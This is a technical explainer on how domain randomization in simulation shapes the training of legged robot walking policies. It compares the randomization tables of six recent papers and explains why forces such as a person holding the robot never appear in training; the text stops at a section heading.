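# What domain randomization covers and omits in training legged robot controllers

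## How are legged robots trained in simulation, and what does domain randomization do?

A legged robot usually has one motor at each leg joint, and its controller is the software that sends those motors commands many times a second. Engineers long built such controllers by hand from simplified equations of motion. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that this approach took months of expert work for every new robot, or even every new manoeuvre. They instead used reinforcement learning, which replaces the equations with a neural network that improves by trial and error. The network produces a movement, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring movements become more likely. Roboticists call the network a *policy*.

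Nearly all the trial and error takes place in a physics simulator. Early in training, a policy falls over constantly, and on hardware a fall can damage the robot and somebody has to stand it up again. Simulation is also fast. For example, Hwangbo and colleagues simulated nine days of walking in four hours on a desktop computer. But the simulated robot never quite matches the real one. *Domain randomization* is a common response. The developer trains the policy on many versions of the robot and its world, drawing each version's friction, weight, motor behaviour and other quantities at random from chosen ranges, and hopes that the real robot behaves like one of them.

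### The training loop

In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motors. Their set-up is fairly typical, so it serves as the example here. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card. Each copy repeats the same cycle every 0.02 seconds of simulated time.

The cycle starts with the *observation*, a list of 48 numbers that the policy receives. Twelve of them give the body's velocity, its rate of turning, the direction of gravity relative to the body (which shows its tilt), and the user's commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The other 36 give the angle, speed and previous command of each joint. Nothing in the list describes the ground or a person or object touching the robot. The policy can detect contact only through its effect on the joints and the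 motion of the body. Other groups vary the list. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added 108 measurements of terrain height around the robot. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, gave a Unitree G1 humanoid a clock signal that marks the rhythm of the gait.

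From the observation the policy computes an *action*: one target angle for each joint, so 12 for the Go1 and 27 for the G1. A much older and simpler piece of engineering, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, turns each target into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the present angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed. The gain $k_p$ acts like the stiffness of a spring pulling the joint towards its target, and $k_d$ acts like a damper that slows it. On ANYmal, the 32 kg dog-sized robot that Hwangbo and colleagues used, $k_p$ was 50 Nm per radian, so a joint 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target gets 5 Nm of torque from the spring term, out of a maximum of 40. The leg need not reach the target, and during training the policy learns to use this error, since a target beyond the leg's reach makes the foot press harder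 on the floor. Target angles also make learning easier, because a network that outputs small offsets from a normal stance can stand from the start, while one that outputs torques spends its early training falling down.

The simulator then calculates how the torques move the body, using ten steps of 0.002 seconds for the Go1. A formula then computes the *reward*. Rudin and colleagues summed nine terms for ANYmal. The main one is $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the difference between commanded and actual horizontal velocity. It equals 1 for perfect tracking and about 0.37 for an error of half a metre per second. Most of the others subtract a little for bouncing, jerky commands, high torques or knocking a knee against a step. Choosing the weight of each term takes judgement. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added a very large penalty for exceeding joint limits after earlier policies had hit those limits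 for single time steps, and Rudin and colleagues had to adjust their weights to get rid of a dragging leg.

The cycle repeats until the *episode* ends. In the ANYmal set-up, this happens after 20 seconds or as soon as the robot falls onto its body. That copy of the robot then restarts from a new state.

Training alternates between walking and learning, usually with an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). In the ANYmal training, each of 4,096 simulated robots walked for 24 time steps, about half a second, which gave 98,304 samples. PPO adjusted the policy on that batch, and the robots continued walking under the updated policy. Training took 1,500 such rounds and under 20 minutes of computing, which works out to about 34 days of simulated walking across all the robots.

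For each sample PPO needs to know whether the action turned out better or worse than usual. A second network, the *critic*, estimates how much reward the policy normally goes on to collect from a given state, and the action's *advantage* $A$ measures how far the outcome beat that estimate. PPO then changes the policy so as to increase the following quantity, which Nie and colleagues write out in nearly this form:

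$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\xi,\,1+\xi)\,A\big)\right]$$

The ratio $w$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\xi$ is a small number. With $\xi = 0.2$, the objective improves as a good action becomes up to 20% more likely or a bad action up to 20% less likely, but not beyond that. This limit keeps one lucky or unlucky batch from ruining a policy that already walks. PPO collects each batch with the current policy, so it learns only from situations that this policy has just been in.

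### The sim-to-real gap

After training, the developer freezes the network and copies it to the robot. The *sim-to-real gap*, called the "reality gap" in older papers, is the difference between the network's behavior in simulation and on the robot. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this gap in *Sim-to-Real* by running the same controllers in simulation and on the robot and comparing the average total reward.

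Controllers trained in simulation can fail on a real robot. Tan and colleagues' small quadruped, Minitaur, fell immediately with its first learned controller, and Hwangbo and colleagues found that a policy trained with idealized motors could not take a single step on ANYmal without falling. Much of the trouble came from motor behaviour and delay. Real torque levels off as current rises, and on Minitaur 15 to 19 milliseconds typically passed between a command and the sensor reading of its effect, but the original simulator assumed no delay. After Tan and colleagues modelled both, a galloping policy ran at 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues instead recorded less than four minutes of motor data and trained a small network to predict the torque. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz still use this approach for the Go1.

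Randomization is for the errors that remain after correcting the simulator, and it does not replace those corrections. When Tan and colleagues left the simulator uncorrected and only added random shoves, the controllers did well in simulation and badly on the robot.

### Averaging over many simulators

Domain randomization first became well known in computer vision. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using crude simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. On real webcam images, it was accurate to about 1.5 cm. They hypothesized that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would be "just another variation" to the network. They credit earlier groups with varying the physics rather than the images.

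Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did this with deep reinforcement learning, for a robot arm that pushed a puck across a table. They randomized 95 quantities, among them masses, friction, damping and sensor noise, and stated the aim as a formula. It is easiest to read in two steps. The first gives the policy $\pi$ a score in one particular simulator:

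$$J_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+r(s_1,a_1)+\dots+r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\,\big]$$

The second averages that score over all the simulators, and training looks for the policy that makes the average as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho_\mu}\big[\,J_\mu(\pi)\,\big]$$

- $\mu$ is one complete set of simulator settings: this friction, these masses, this motor gain. The simulator draws most of them when an episode starts and holds them until it ends.
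- $\rho_\mu$ is the distribution from which $\mu$ comes. The developer chooses it, usually as a list of ranges.
- $\tau$ is a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, and $p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)$ is how likely that sequence is when policy $\pi$ acts in simulator $\mu$.
- $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the sum adds it up over the $T$ steps of the episode.
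- Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over trajectories in the first line and over simulators in the second.

Training for walking policies normally also discounts later rewards. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz multiply a reward's weight by 0.99 for each step into the future, which halves the weight about 1.4 seconds ahead.

Because the formula is an average, a setting that appears in one episode out of a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight, so a policy can score well overall even if it fails in that setting every time. A setting that $\rho_\mu$ never produces gets no weight, so training neither encourages nor discourages any behaviour in it.

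In the puck experiments, a simple network trained without randomization failed in all 10 attempts on the real arm, while the same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in two thirds of 12. These are small samples, but chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The randomized network does not receive $\mu$ as an input, so it needs one behaviour that works tolerably across the whole range of $\mu$. Peng and colleagues therefore also tried a network with memory, which can infer the puck's properties from the last few movements. It succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts.

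Tan and colleagues found that randomized controllers for the Minitaur earned a lower average reward across a set of simulated test conditions, but their results varied less from one condition to the next. These controllers learned cautious gaits, and the researchers advised using randomization only where necessary. Hwangbo and colleagues still used randomization for the larger ANYmal, training on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and dimensions. The resulting policies kept working for more than three months, while the real robot gained about 2 kg of equipment and a drive with a spring three times stiffer.

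The method is still routine. In 2026, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz randomized friction, masses and starting poses much as earlier researchers did. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reports using the same method, PPO plus randomization in 4,096 parallel copies, for each of about 1,000 simulated robot designs.

### What ends up in the training distribution

A list of ranges looks like a description of what the policy has practised, but it covers only a part. Peng and colleagues' expression for the probability of a trajectory, with the settings $\mu$ written in, shows the rest:

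$$p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\mu)$$

The *training distribution* is everything the policy meets in training and how often it meets it. Three things in this formula shape it.

*Physical settings* such as friction, mass and motor strength enter through the last factor, which gives the next state when the robot takes action $a_t$ in a world with settings $\mu$. Random pushes belong here too, since the developer schedules them in the same way. Most published randomization tables consist largely of such entries.

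*Starting states* are drawn from $p(s_0)$. Hwangbo and colleagues began half of their walking episodes from random poses and speeds, and the other half from states in earlier trajectories. To train a separate policy for getting up after a fall, they dropped the simulated ANYmal from a height of one metre at random angles and started each episode from wherever it lay 1.2 seconds later. The same simulator produced very different experience for the two policies, largely because the episodes began differently.

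*States the policy reaches by itself* depend on the actions it samples from $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, and no table lists them. They also change during training. Rudin and colleagues found that simulation time fell by half between the first minutes of training and the end, because robots that had learned to avoid crashing touched the ground less with their bodies and knees. Late in training, a policy that walks well therefore gets little new data on sprawled positions, and PPO does not reuse old batches. Widening the friction range changes this only indirectly, by making the robot slip more often, and the rules that end an episode after a fall keep the policy from training on what would have come next.

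### Support and coverage

The *support* of training is the set of conditions it can produce, however rarely. *Coverage* is the extent to which real operating conditions fall within the support and occur often enough in training for the policy to learn them.

A developer training a robot dog for a family house might draw friction evenly between 0.5 and 1.25, the range that Rudin and colleagues used. That range covers the living-room carpet well but leaves out a soapy bathroom tile with a friction of 0.2. The developer might also draw payload and motor strength at random, each independently. A fairly slippery kitchen floor, a heavy bag on the robot's back and weak motors may each fall within their ranges. But if each is in the worst tenth of its range, all three occur together in only one episode in a thousand, or about four of the 4,096 simulated copies at any moment, so the controller gets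 little training on that combination.

Randomizing friction and mass cannot reproduce what happens when a child picks a robot dog up by the belly. In a simulator with nothing to hang from, a robot with all four feet off the ground is falling and will land within a fraction of a second, so training never includes a body hanging still in the air, however wide the randomization ranges are.

When observations fall outside the range seen in training, the policy still produces 12 joint targets, typically 50 times a second. These targets are hard to predict, and Rudin and colleagues sent them to ANYmal's motors with no further filter or check. Hwangbo and colleagues found that the choice of activation function, the mathematical function applied inside the network, strongly affected behaviour on the real robot even when two policies did equally well in simulation. They attributed this to unbounded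 functions, which can produce very large actions in states that training never visited, and they chose a bounded one. Tan and colleagues suspected a similar problem when controllers that received more sensor readings did worse on the Minitaur, because the more readings an observation contains, the less likely a real one is to resemble any from training. Neither group isolated the cause. Policies can sometimes work outside their training range. An ANYmal policy trained on forward commands only up to 1 m/s ran reliably at 1.2 m/s when commanded to go 1.23 m/s, though this was only slightly beyond the training range and in a familiar direction.

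## Which conditions do training pipelines vary?

Papers on learned walking usually list their randomized quantities in a table, often in an appendix. Six of these tables, from 2025 and 2026, appear side by side below. This is a small sample, and the counts in this section apply only to those six papers.

Three of the papers train the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints in the version they use. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains it to imitate up to 102 million frames of human movement. *From Experts to a Generalist* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar imitation controller called BumbleBee. *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trains the G1 to cross stairs and stepping stones with depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses much the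 same problem with another humanoid, the AgiBot X2. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 70 kg humanoid to sprint. *ODYSSEY* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the only four-legged robot of the group, which also has an arm.

| Paper and robot | Friction | Added or scaled mass | Motor or gain scaling | Delay | Push size and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, AgiBot X2 humanoid | 0.2 to 1.25 | trunk −2 to +12.5 kg; links ×0.9 to 1.1 | strength ×0.8 to 1.2; gains ×0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 2 control steps (up to 40 ms) | ±0.4 m/s every 12 s |
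| Huang and colleagues, 70 kg humanoid | 0.3 to 1.0* | trunk ±5 kg* | gains ×0.8 to 1.2* | 0 to 20 ms | ±1.0 m/s every 5 to 10 s |
| Zeng and colleagues, Unitree G1 | static 0.3 to 1.6; dynamic 0.3 to 1.2 | hands +0 to 1.0 kg* | not listed | not listed | ±0.5 m/s every 1 to 3 s* |
| Zhang and colleagues, Unitree G1 | 0.5 to 1.25 | trunk −1 to +3 kg; links ×0.9 to 1.2 | not listed | 0 to 20 ms | not listed |
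| Wang and colleagues, BumbleBee, Unitree G1 | 0.5 to 1.25 | links ×0.8 to 1.2 | gains ×0.75 to 1.25 | 20 to 40 ms | 0.5 m/s every 10 s |
| Wang and colleagues, ODYSSEY, quadruped with arm | 0.4 to 2.0 | trunk ±5 kg*; end of arm +0 to 0.2 kg* | gains ×0.8 to 1.2 | not listed | ±0.5 m/s*, interval not given |

An asterisk marks an entry whose label or unit is inferred from neighbouring rows and the text of the paper. "Not listed" means only that the paper's table has no row for the quantity, but the code may still vary it. This matters most for Zhang and colleagues, whose table covers the second of two training stages. In the first stage, they trained a separate expert policy for each kind of terrain, giving it exact ground heights. In the second, they trained one camera-based policy to imitate the experts.

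### When the values change

The table by Huang and colleagues is the clearest example because it has a separate column for timing. Before training starts, they assign each simulated robot its own friction, trunk mass and centre of mass, which stay fixed for the whole run. At each reset, when an episode ends and the robot starts again, they draw new multipliers for the motors. They push the robot every 5 to 10 seconds. Sensor noise, where developers use it, normally takes a new value at every time step.

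If a value is drawn only once, at start-up, the policy trains on at most one value per simulated robot. This is rarely a problem now. Huang and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots on each of eight graphics cards, so their policy trained with 32,768 separate draws of friction.

Each simulated copy of the robot keeps the same floor friction throughout training, so it never walks from one surface onto another, whereas a real robot may step off dry pavement onto wet tile. This could matter for a policy with memory. The sprinting policy reads the last ten observations, or 0.2 seconds, and can in principle estimate its grip from recent slips. In training, that estimate never goes out of date. Zeng and colleagues also set their physical parameters at the start of training, so the same limit applies to their friction values.

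### The ground and the body

Friction appears in all six tables. The simulator lets a foot push sideways on the floor only up to a limit:

$$|f_t| \le \mu f_n$$

$f_n$ is the force pressing the foot down, $f_t$ is the sideways force and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. On a slope, the foot holds as long as $\mu$ exceeds the tangent of the slope's angle. The foot starts to slide at about 11 degrees when $\mu$ is 0.2, the lowest value in the table, and at about 27 degrees when $\mu$ is 0.5. The range represents floors the developer cannot foresee, as well as dust, water and worn soles.

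The friction coefficient a paper reports may differ from the effective friction at the foot, because a simulator combines the coefficients of both surfaces by averaging them, multiplying them or following some other rule. The steepest ramps used by Zhang and colleagues slope at 37 degrees, where a foot needs a coefficient of about 0.75 to stand. If the drawn coefficients applied directly, the lowest third of their range would be too slippery. If the simulator instead averages each draw with a floor coefficient of 1.0, the lowest effective friction is 0.75 and almost every draw gives enough grip. Two papers that report the same friction range may therefore have used different effective friction in training.

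Zeng and colleagues distinguish static friction, which acts on a foot at rest, from dynamic friction, which acts on a sliding foot. If the two are drawn independently, dynamic friction exceeds static friction in about 35% of draws, which rarely happens with real materials. Simulator code can prevent this, but a table of ranges does not show whether it did.

Restitution is the bounciness of a contact, from 0 for no rebound to 1 for a full rebound. Varying it represents hard or springy floors and rubber feet. Among the six, only Huang and colleagues seem to vary it, from 0 to 0.5, though the label "restitution" is again an inference.

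The mass rows cover errors in the design files, added equipment and cargo. Their ranges often allow larger increases than decreases because robots tend to gain weight. For example, Yu and colleagues draw the trunk's added mass uniformly from −2 to +12.5 kg, so their average training robot is 5.25 kg heavier than the original model. Scaling the mass of each link (a rigid segment of the body) covers smaller errors in the arms and legs.

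A real robot can easily fall outside the range randomized in training. For a timed 100 m run, Huang and colleagues used a lighter version of their robot that weighed 60 kg instead of 70 kg. If they trained that policy on the 70 kg model, the 10 kg difference was twice the 5 kg that their randomization allows. The robot still finished in 14 seconds.

Five papers also vary the centre of mass, which shifts when someone mounts a battery or computer off-centre. The maximum shift ranges from 2.5 cm forwards or backwards (Zeng and colleagues) to 10 cm (Yu and colleagues). If a 20 kg trunk has its centre of mass 10 cm too far forward, gravity adds about 20 Nm of torque that tips the robot forward, and the legs have to resist it at every step.

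### Motors and delay

The motor rows change the PD controller from the previous section. Motor strength multiplies the whole torque, while gain scaling multiplies the stiffness $k_p$ and the damping $k_d$. Scaling both gains by the same factor has the same effect as scaling motor strength by that factor, apart from torque limits. The two rows therefore overlap, and their effects multiply. In the training used by Yu and colleagues, the joint stiffness can fall to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of its normal value. These rows represent heat, battery voltage, gearbox wear and differences between individual motors.

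Drawing the two gains separately also changes how a joint moves. The damping ratio measures how quickly a joint stops swinging around its target:

$$\zeta = \frac{k_d}{2\sqrt{k_p I}}$$

$I$ is the inertia that the motor has to turn. In BumbleBee, Wang and colleagues vary each gain by up to 25% in either direction. If the draws are independent, the damping ratio can range from 0.67 to 1.44 times its normal value, so the policy trains with some joints that overshoot their targets and others that approach them slowly.

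Delay is the time between computing a command and the motor acting on it. A simulator imitates it by applying each command some steps late. Huang and colleagues delay each command by 0 to 4 physics steps of 5 milliseconds. Even short delays matter at high speed, because a joint turning at 10 radians per second moves 0.2 radians (11 degrees) in 20 milliseconds.

The three G1 papers use different delay settings, though all three groups ran their policies on real G1s. Zhang and colleagues use 0 to 20 milliseconds and Wang and colleagues use 20 to 40, so the ranges overlap only at 20. Zeng and colleagues list no delay. The groups may be counting different parts of the chain from sensor to motor, because delay entries rarely specify where measurement begins. Success on a real robot does not show which range was right either, since other methods may have contributed. The BumbleBee group, for instance,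 also recorded real movements and used them to correct the simulator.

Joint offsets simulate a joint sensor with a slightly wrong zero point. Zeng and colleagues shift the default joint angles by up to 0.01 radians, and Huang and colleagues appear to use 0.02. If the foot is 0.8 m below the hip, a 0.02-radian error at the hip moves the foot by 1.6 cm. *ODYSSEY* also has a joint row, but it sets starting poses rather than calibration errors.

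### Sensor noise and cameras

None of the six randomization tables gives a range for noise in the joint and body readings, but the policies may still train on noisy readings. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give their experts exact readings and their camera-based policy noisy ones. Developers often keep this noise in a separate part of the settings, so a randomization table can understate the variation a policy was trained on.

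The two papers that use depth cameras list the camera errors they simulate. Zhang and colleagues move each simulated camera by up to 2.5 cm along each axis, turn it by up to 3 degrees and change its field of view by up to 2 degrees. They also blank out 5% of the pixels and add noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the measured distance. Yu and colleagues use smaller errors of 1 cm and 1 degree, and add their noise to pixels where the robot's own body blocks the view.

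These errors are large compared with the spare room on a step. A 3-degree tilt shifts a stair edge one metre away by about 5 cm in the camera's view. A G1 foot is 21 cm long, which leaves 4 cm to spare on a 25 cm step.

Both groups describe rendering only the terrain and the robot's own body. If they rendered nothing else, a person standing in front of the robot or a hand reaching towards it would never appear in the simulated images. Zhang and colleagues cover the sides of some images with random values, but they do this to prepare the policy for narrow stairs and ramps.

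### Terrain and commands

In these simulators, a program generates the terrain as a rigid surface before training, and most developers arrange it by difficulty. In the scheme that Rudin and colleagues introduced, robots start on easy tiles, move to harder ones when they cross a tile, and drop back when they cover too little ground. Roboticists call this a *curriculum*. The terrain a policy practises on therefore depends partly on how well it already walks.

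The range of terrain follows the task. Huang and colleagues train their sprinter on fairly flat ground:

- 50% is rough, with bumps of 0.5 to 3.5 cm.
- 20% is wavy, with an amplitude of 1 to 3 cm.
- 30% slopes up or down, at no more than about 8.5 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues use steps up to 27 cm high and stepping stones with gaps of up to 70 cm. In BumbleBee, Wang and colleagues list only "flat" and "rough" terrain.

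Policies can handle terrain somewhat outside their training range. On the physical G1, Zhang and colleagues' policy climbed stairs with steps 22 cm deep, although the shallowest steps in the experts' training were 25 cm deep. In simulation, Yu and colleagues' policy crossed a 90 cm gap and climbed a 45 cm platform, both beyond its curriculum. Their robot also walked up real grassy slopes, though their paper describes only rigid training terrain. These are modest departures from training conditions, like ANYmal's slightly faster walking in the previous section.

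Training also varies the commands a policy must follow. For each episode, Huang and colleagues sample a heading near the robot's initial direction. They compute the turning command from the remaining heading error and use the commanded speeds to assign a label of standing, turning, walking or running. Their speed curriculum stopped at 5.5 m/s, but in a second simulator the policy followed a 6.5 m/s command to within about 0.1 m/s. In *ODYSSEY*, Wang and colleagues also sample target positions for the arm. They fix each target's height relative to the world so that uneven ground does not move the target.

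The imitation papers replace speed commands with recorded movements, so the choice of recordings limits what the robot practises. For BumbleBee, Wang and colleagues started with AMASS, a public collection of human motion that includes crawling and climbing, and kept 8,179 sequences after filtering for quality. Zeng and colleagues used up to 184,206 sequences, but they note that no finite dataset covers every behaviour and that rare ones may still be missing.

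### Pushes

These simulators usually model a push as a sudden change in velocity. At a scheduled moment, the program picks a random horizontal velocity and applies it to the trunk in a single step, without simulating a contact or a force. Legged_gym, the training code that Rudin and colleagues released, overwrites the trunk's horizontal velocity with the random one, while NVIDIA's newer Isaac Lab adds the random velocity to the existing one. The two methods have nearly the same effect on a standing robot, but if a robot is running at 3 m/s, overwriting its velocity with one below 1 m/s cuts its speed by more than 2 m/s in a single step.

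The size of a push is easier to grasp as momentum:

$$J = m\,\Delta v$$

Huang and colleagues change the velocity of a 70 kg robot by up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis. A 1 m/s change takes 70 newton-seconds, equivalent to a 350 N push lasting 0.2 seconds. A diagonal push can reach 1.4 m/s, but the average is about 0.77 m/s. The same pushes also change vertical velocity by up to 0.2 m/s and rotation about each axis by up to 0.78 radians per second. Zeng and colleagues also include vertical and rotational changes, but the other push rows list only horizontal speed.

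The timing of pushes varies more than their size. Yu and colleagues push the robot every 12 seconds, so a typical 20-second episode contains at most one push. Zeng and colleagues list a "push duration" of 1 to 3 seconds, which is probably the time between pushes, since a change of velocity has no duration. If so, their robot receives about six times as many pushes per minute and spends far more of its training recovering.

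A push is a poor substitute for a person grabbing the robot and holding on, partly because the robot is free again afterward.

### Loads and forces on the hands

Recent papers add disturbances at the hands, because humanoids now carry things. The simplest method is to make the hand heavier. Zeng and colleagues add up to 1 kg, mainly to allow for different grippers. Wang and colleagues' *ODYSSEY* adds up to 0.2 kg to the end of the arm so that the robot can handle objects of unknown weight.

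Zhang and colleagues instead train their experts with forces applied to the hands, only along the vertical axis and on a curriculum. Unlike a push, such a force can last, and the robot has to keep walking under it. With a 2.5 kg load, the full method completed its test course in 10 of 10 attempts, while a version trained without the forces completed 3 of 10. On the physical robot, the policy completed the course in three of five attempts both with a 2 kg load and without one.

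In one of the failures with the load, the load swung from its passive hook and moved the combined centre of mass further than the training forces had prepared the policy for. A vertical force, like those used in training, does not swing and has no inertia of its own. It is a good model of a steady weight, but a poor model of a loose bag or a person pulling on the robot's arm.

### The defaults that come with the software

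Many developers start with public code and edit its example settings. The values below come from the 2025 versions of that code. They can change between releases, and the settings for individual robots often override them.

| Example settings | Friction | Trunk mass | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| legged_gym, base configuration | 0.5 to 1.25 | ±1 kg, switched off | up to ±1 m/s every 15 s |
| Isaac Lab, general walking task | fixed at 0.8 static, 0.6 dynamic | ±5 kg | up to ±0.5 m/s every 10 to 15 s |
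| MuJoCo Playground, Unitree G1 walking task | 0.4 to 1.0 | ±1 kg | 0.1 to 2.0 m/s every 5 to 10 s |

Some of these defaults appear in the six papers. Zhang and colleagues and the BumbleBee group use the same friction range as legged_gym, and Yu and colleagues use its upper limit. The trunk mass and push size in *ODYSSEY* match Isaac Lab's. These matches suggest that some ranges come from an example file rather than from measurements of the robot, but they don't prove it.

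A training pipeline can include a randomization function without varying the condition it controls. Isaac Lab's general task has a function that randomizes friction, but the lower and upper limits are equal, so friction stays constant until a developer changes them. The task also has a function that applies a lasting external force and torque, or wrench, to the trunk, which is the kind of disturbance closest to a person holding the robot. Its default range is zero to zero, so it has no effect unless a developer changes it.

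### Common, occasional and absent conditions

All six papers vary friction and some part of the robot's mass, although Zeng and colleagues change only the mass of the hands. Five shift the centre of mass, and five list pushes. Four scale the motors or gains, and four include a delay.

The remaining items are less common. Two papers list extra hand mass, and two appear to include joint offsets. Only one applies lasting forces to the hands, and only one seems to vary restitution. Both papers that use depth cameras randomize the camera errors.

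None of the six randomization tables includes any of the following:

- a lasting force on the trunk
- a robot held off the ground
- contact with a person or another moving body
- a leg caught in something
- plants or soft ground
- a motor that stops working, since the weakest joint in any table keeps about 70% of its strength

Some real robots have handled conditions on this list, as the AgiBot X2 did on grass, but randomization did not directly expose their policies to those conditions during training.

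The six papers also vary simulator parameters, but none lists changes to the simulator's basic rules for contact. Wang and colleagues tested BumbleBee in a second simulator, MuJoCo, which calculates contacts differently. The policy completed 89.6% of the movements in its training simulator and 66.8% in MuJoCo.

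## Why do some real conditions never appear in training?

The randomization tables in the previous section don't include a robot being held off the ground. Randomizing friction, mass or motor strength changes parameters in the robot's equation of motion. A hand, rope or vine adds a force to that equation, and most training set-ups leave that force at zero, however wide their randomization ranges are. Other conditions are missing because they occur too rarely for the policy to learn from, or because the policy learns to avoid them.

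### The equation of motion

Engineers describe a legged robot with one equation that covers the trunk and all the joints together. *CompliantWBC* (2026), a paper on controlling heavy humanoids, writes it in nearly this form:

$$M\dot{\nu} + h = S^{\top}\tau + \sum_{c} J_c^{\top}\lambda_c + \sum_{i} J_i^{\top} f_i$$

Inertia times acceleration, plus gravity and the effects of the moving limbs on one another, equals the motor torques plus the forces from the ground and anything else that touches the robot.

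- $\nu$ is a list of velocities, six for the trunk (three for travel and three for turning) and one for each joint. $\dot{\nu}$ holds the matching accelerations.
- $M$ is the mass matrix, which gives the resistance of each part to acceleration in the present posture.
- $h$ collects gravity and the forces that arise because the limbs are already moving.
- $\tau$ holds the motor torques from the PD controller, and $S^{\top}$ assigns each torque to its own joint.
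- $\lambda_c$ is the force from the ground at contact $c$, and $f_i$ is an outside force (and turning force) on body part $i$.
- Each $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of lever arms that converts a force at one point into its effect on the trunk and every joint.

The matrix $S^{\top}$ has only zeros in the six rows for the trunk. No motor acts on the trunk from outside, a property that *SixthSense* (2026) and *Contact-Consistent Interaction Dynamics Normalization for Predictive Physical Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) both build into their equations. For vertical motion of the whole robot, with mass $m$ and centre-of-mass acceleration $a$, the trunk rows reduce to this:

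$$m\,a = F_{\text{ground}} + F_{\text{outside}} - m\,g$$

The motors affect this equation only through $F_{\text{ground}}$. When the feet are in the air, the motors can swing the legs and twist the body, but they cannot change the path of the centre of mass. During training, the policy learns which joint targets produce which ground forces, which is of little use in the air.

### Coefficients, velocities and forces

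Most of the published randomization settings affect one of the first four rows below.

| Part of the equation | What training varies |
|---|---|
| $M$ and $h$ | masses, centre of mass, sometimes gravity |
| $\tau$ | motor strength, gains, delay |
| $\lambda_c$ | friction limit, bounciness, shape of the ground |
| $\nu$ | pushes replace it or add to it at scheduled moments |
| $f_i$ | usually nothing |

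Changing a coefficient such as mass does not have the same effect as adding a force. Removing 10 kg from the trunk of a simulated 35 kg humanoid, roughly the weight of a Unitree G1, reduces the load on its feet. The robot still falls at 9.81 m/s² when it steps off a ledge, because its weight and inertia shrink together. If a person instead pulls upward on the full 35 kg robot with 98 N, the weight of 10 kg, it falls at about 7 m/s². With a pull of 343 N, which equals its full weight, it does not fall.

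While the robot stands still, a lighter trunk and an upward pull put the same load on its legs, so randomized mass is a fair substitute for a small steady vertical force. But the randomized range covers only small forces. Two of the six tables remove at most 5 kg, which corresponds to an upward pull of 49 N, a seventh of the humanoid's weight.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* uses some of the widest published ranges, with friction from 0.05 to 2.0 and motor strength from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. It redraws these values about every ten seconds while the robot is walking, so the floor can become slippery in the middle of an episode. The setting closest to an outside force is gravity, which varies by about 1 m/s² in either direction, equivalent to a steady vertical force of at most 35 N on a 35 kg robot. (The paper gives the range as −8.81 to 10.81, but the minus sign is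 probably a typo, since it would turn gravity upside down in about half of the draws.)

The force from a hand or rope also depends on where the robot is and how it moves. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HAFO*, model the pull of a rope on a humanoid as a spring and a damper. The pull on the body is approximately:

$$F = K_p\,(x_{\text{anchor}} - x) + K_d\,(\dot{x}_{\text{anchor}} - \dot{x})$$

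Here $x$ is the body's position, $x_{\text{anchor}}$ is the point the rope pulls it towards, $K_p$ is the stiffness and $K_d$ is the damping. In their comparison, a spring without damping made the simulated robot oscillate strongly.

A scheduled push has the same size whatever the robot does, but a firm grip acts like a spring and pulls harder as the robot steps away from the hand. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, for example, the pull is 100 N when the robot has moved 10 cm away and 200 N at 20 cm. The steps that help a robot recover from a push can therefore make a grip pull harder. A vine around a leg works in much the same way.

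Where a force acts on the robot also matters. A sideways pull of 50 N on a hand that hangs half a metre below the shoulder puts 25 Nm on the shoulder joint, and the load passes through the waist to the legs. A push applied as a change in the trunk's velocity loads no particular joint. *HumanX* (2026) rearranges the equation of motion to show that a robot could, in principle, estimate an outside force from its own joints, and that a policy might learn to do this implicitly. But if the outside force $f_i$ is zero throughout training, learning this does not increase the policy's reward.

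### A push compared with a hold

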